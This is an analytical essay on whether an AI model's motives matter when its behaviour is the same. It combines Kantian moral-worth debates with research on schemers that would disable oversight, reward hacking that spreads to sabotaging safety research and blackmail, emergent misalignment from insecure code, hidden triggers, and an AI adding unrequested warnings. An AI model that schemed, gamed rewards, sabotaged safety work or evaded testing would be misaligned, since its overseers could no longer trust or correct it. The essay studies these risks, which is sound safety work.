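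Investigators could also practise on models whose motives someone already knows, such as those Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*. A harder test would use two models that take the same harmful action, one by mistake and the other knowingly. If investigators couldn't tell which was which, we should be less confident in their conclusions about ordinary models. If they could, the methods might still fail on motives that arise by accident, which may be less tidy than those researchers create.

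None of these tests removes the problem of evaluation awareness. To address it, developers could check whether the same features affect a model's behaviour in records of ordinary use, which has fewer signs of being a test. Serious misconduct may be too rare to compare this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. Milder behaviour, such as adding an unrequested warning to an email, may be common enough.

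## Does the motive matter when the conduct is the same?

Suppose investigators searched the records of a model's ordinary use and found nothing wrong. They might still want to know its motives, just as we might with a merchant who has always charged fair prices. They might want to decide how much credit the agent deserves for what it has done, or to predict what it will do in new situations. These purposes call for different evidence, and someone can care about prediction without thinking that a language model deserves credit for anything.

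### Credit for doing the right thing

Barbara Herman defended Kant's refusal to give sympathy moral worth in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981). In her example, someone sees a person struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, and feels an immediate wish to help. Sympathy responds to the struggle, not to whether helping is right, so it would move the helper just as strongly if the load were a stolen painting. Herman therefore thinks it is luck when sympathy leads to the right act, even if this happens nearly every time. When a person acts from duty, doing the right thing is not luck, because they are interested in whether the act is right.

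In Herman's view, someone can be fond of a neighbour and still help from duty, as long as duty is the motive they act on. Duty can also limit other motives. For example, someone might help carry a load out of sympathy but would put it down if they learned it was stolen.

Nomy Arpaly rejected the link between credit and duty in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Her best-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and Jim's humanity is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits similarly proposed in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010) that an act has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. On this view, a merchant who refuses to cheat a child because it would leave her worse off can deserve full credit,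 even if he never thinks about duty.

On Herman's view, the observer has to find out whether the agent acted because the act was right. The experiments with envelopes and changing partners failed to separate that motive from feeling. On the view that Arpaly and Markovits share, the observer has to find out which features of the situation moved the agent, and counterfactual tests are good at that. If Gina passes tomatoes only to cooks who need them, and their need is what makes helping right, it hardly matters on this view whether she thinks of helping as a duty. The observer still has to rule out a wish for thanks. They also need an answer from moral theory about what makes helping right before they can interpret the experiment.

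Asking the agent would help less on Arpaly's view. Huck would say he had done wrong, and he would be mistaken.

A person can also deserve credit for an act without being reliable. Markovits imagines a dog lover who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same moment. She thinks he still deserves credit, since he acted for the right reasons at the time. But people who might depend on him in the future would want to know that he might save his dog instead.

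### Motives that earn the same score

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based their *behavioural selection model* on this. For any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, they ask whether those actions help the computation keep or gain influence.

To answer this, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding model, its actions affect whether the code passes the tests, the test results affect the reward, and the reward affects which computations will still be influential in *deployment*, when people put the model to use. A motive is *fit* if the actions it favours lead to its own survival. Three main classes of motive can be as fit as possible:

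| Class | What it aims at | Why it scores well in training | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or having influence in deployment | High scores are what they want, or lead directly to it | Whatever seems likely to be rewarded or to keep them in use |
| Schemers | Something influence makes possible, such as long-term power | High scores get them into deployment | Disable oversight when they expect to succeed |
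| Kludges | A mixture of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Each aim pays off in the tasks that produced it | Depends on the mixture, and may look much like training |

As in the busy market, all three classes predict the same behaviour, so which is most likely depends on the starting probabilities. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several conflicting influences on these probabilities. A single aim that covers every task may be simpler than a mixture. Many different long-term aims would lead to scheming, so training is more likely to produce one of them. But a schemer has to work out why a high score serves its aim, and training may favour motives that don't require this step.

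A model with honest motives can be at a disadvantage. If a coding test contains an error, a model that writes correct code fails it, while a model that wants the reward writes whatever passes. Developers can correct for this by rejecting models that behave badly on separate checks, but scheming models have a reason to behave well on those checks too.

Even similar motives within a class can carry different risks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a model that wants the most reward for a whole task with one that wants the highest return on its current action, where later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end, both behave the same way. But suppose they can have 5 points immediately or 6 points one step later, and the second model values a reward 20% less for each step of delay. The first model waits for the 6 points, while the second takes the 5 because the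 later 6 are worth only 4.8 to it. Redwood Research thinks the second model might be less likely to seize power, since that takes more than one action.

Developers could look for reward-seekers with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants only immediate reward should accept, even if the developers then refuse to deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed should decline, and so should a schemer and a model with the intended motives. Training models to decline may produce a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers.

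In 2026 Mallen explained why the motive matters. A model that cheats on coding tests may have a general desire for reward, or it may just have picked up tricks that worked in training. The general desire could lead a more capable model to find new ways of getting reward, including manipulating people, while the tricks probably wouldn't.

Critics objected that the model omits reflection, and Mallen agreed that reflection might be the dominant influence on an AI's motives. An AI with several conflicting aims might think about them and decide to keep only some. Similarly, a merchant who learned honesty because it was good for business might come to believe in it. His past profits would then be a poor guide to his conduct. The objection is more serious for future systems than for current ones, which tend to lose coherence over very long stretches of work.

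Like inverse reinforcement learning, the model can also fit any behaviour at all unless somebody first says which motives are plausible.

### The same code, with and without a good reason

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the apparent purpose of an act can affect what a model learns from it. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or recommending dangerous medical treatments. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

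Betley and colleagues then kept the flawed code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour.

One explanation is that training works like an inference from conduct to character. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into someone's code half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so 1% of the time. A single unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the odds stay the same. On this account, the training makes the model more like an assistant that would have written the code, which is also the kind that gives bad medical advice. Nadaf contrasts this with the possibility that the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of changes that help a model write insecure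 code but also affect unrelated behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. These two were among the largest. The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, and stopping early avoided it while preserving an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. The researchers compared insecure code with secure code, so they didn't test the effect of a stated purpose.

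Nadaf tested this in a model with 14 billion parameters. The first step of training on unexplained insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version. But by the end of training, the educational models gave harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained on unexplained code. In this model, the good reason made a small difference to the first training step but did not visibly protect against harmful answers.

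In larger models, an educational framing may give less protection than it seems to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for educational purposes and found almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, with a mention of preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

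### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on Anthropic's own training tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did things nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people.

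They then repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the later tests did not include that permission. Anthropic has since used this technique, known as *inoculation prompting*, in training some Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open model, and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. They scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on ten combined measures, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models told that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior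 in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described cheating favorably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models given no permission. Part of the increase appeared before reinforcement learning began. This result is a reason not to rely on a model's statements about an act to predict what it will learn from doing it.

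Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at UK AISI had less success reproducing Anthropic's findings in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their open models often learned to cheat, but broader misbehaviour varied greatly between models and runs. A prompt asking the model to cheat even produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

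Researchers also disagree about why permission works when it does. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt used throughout training can become a cue. The model learns to misbehave when the prompt is present and misbehaves less when it is absent, regardless of the prompt's content. If that were the whole explanation, the apparent purpose of the act would be irrelevant.

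The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on code written to pass only the visible test. Asking for such code during training reduced later cheating, while unrelated instructions, such as not to use a particular programming language, were much less effective. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong prompts of this kind cut broad misbehaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models and did better than placebo prompts. But Wichers and colleagues found that changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective, which is hard to explain if the model is simply learning that the act was permitted.

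These experiments show that a model can learn different things from identical outputs, depending on what it is told about them. They are weaker evidence that the model acquires different motives, because a model that has learned to misbehave only in certain situations can look the same as one that has learned not to misbehave.

### Could enough testing make motives irrelevant?

If two agents would act alike in every situation they will ever meet, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Herman might give credit to only one of them, but nobody else would be affected. Those who think a motive is only a summary of choices can add that wider testing brings us closer to this case, where we could stop asking about motives.

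This argument works well for a system with a narrow job. Suppose developers test a letter-sorting program on 3,000 letters drawn at random from the post, and it makes no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. The program can't recognise a test, it doesn't change afterwards, and tomorrow's letters will be much like today's, so asking why it sorts them correctly would add little.

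A model can also have a bad tendency that its users can rarely trigger by typing. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the usual English prompt with an invented word that they removed from the model's vocabulary after training. In one model taught to give reckless advice about sport, typing the English prompt produced harmful answers 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation, but only 0.1% of the time after theirs. They found that the tendency was hidden rather than deleted. The difference may not matter to people who can only type to the model, but it could matter to someone who has a copy of it, because a computer search for unusual prompts brought back much of the bad advice in one of the three models and some of it in another.

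Random testing works less well when bad behaviour depends on a rare cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. Suppose one real request in 10,000 contains such a cue. A test of 3,000 random requests would have about a 7% chance of catching even one harmful answer triggered by the cue, while a million requests from users would produce about 25.

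A schemer would be even harder to catch this way, because its cue would be a real chance to take power. Developers can't safely offer that chance in a test, and a fake one may not convince the model.

As with the sale to a lone customer, a tester needs an idea about motives to know which test is worth running. Defenders of testing can reply that Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden behaviour by testing, but the researchers knew what was in the training data and chose their cues to match. Someone who suspects that a model is scheming would likewise test how it behaves when its situation suggests that nobody can stop it, rather than ask it another thousand coding questions.

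An experiment could measure how much ideas about a model's motives help predict its behavior. Researchers could train pairs of models on the same outputs with different stated purposes, and keep the pairs that behave alike on a large set of tests. One team would see only the test results, while another would also see the training data and the models' inner workings. Both would predict how each model will behave in new situations chosen by a third team, some of which would include cues from the training data.

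If the team with only the test results predicted as well as the other, information about motives would have added nothing. If that team did worse, the researchers should repeat the comparison with ten and then a hundred times as many tests. A gap that shrank towards zero would support the case for wide testing, at least for models like these. If the gap persisted, developers would have good reason to keep investigating motives even when a model's conduct looks faultless.
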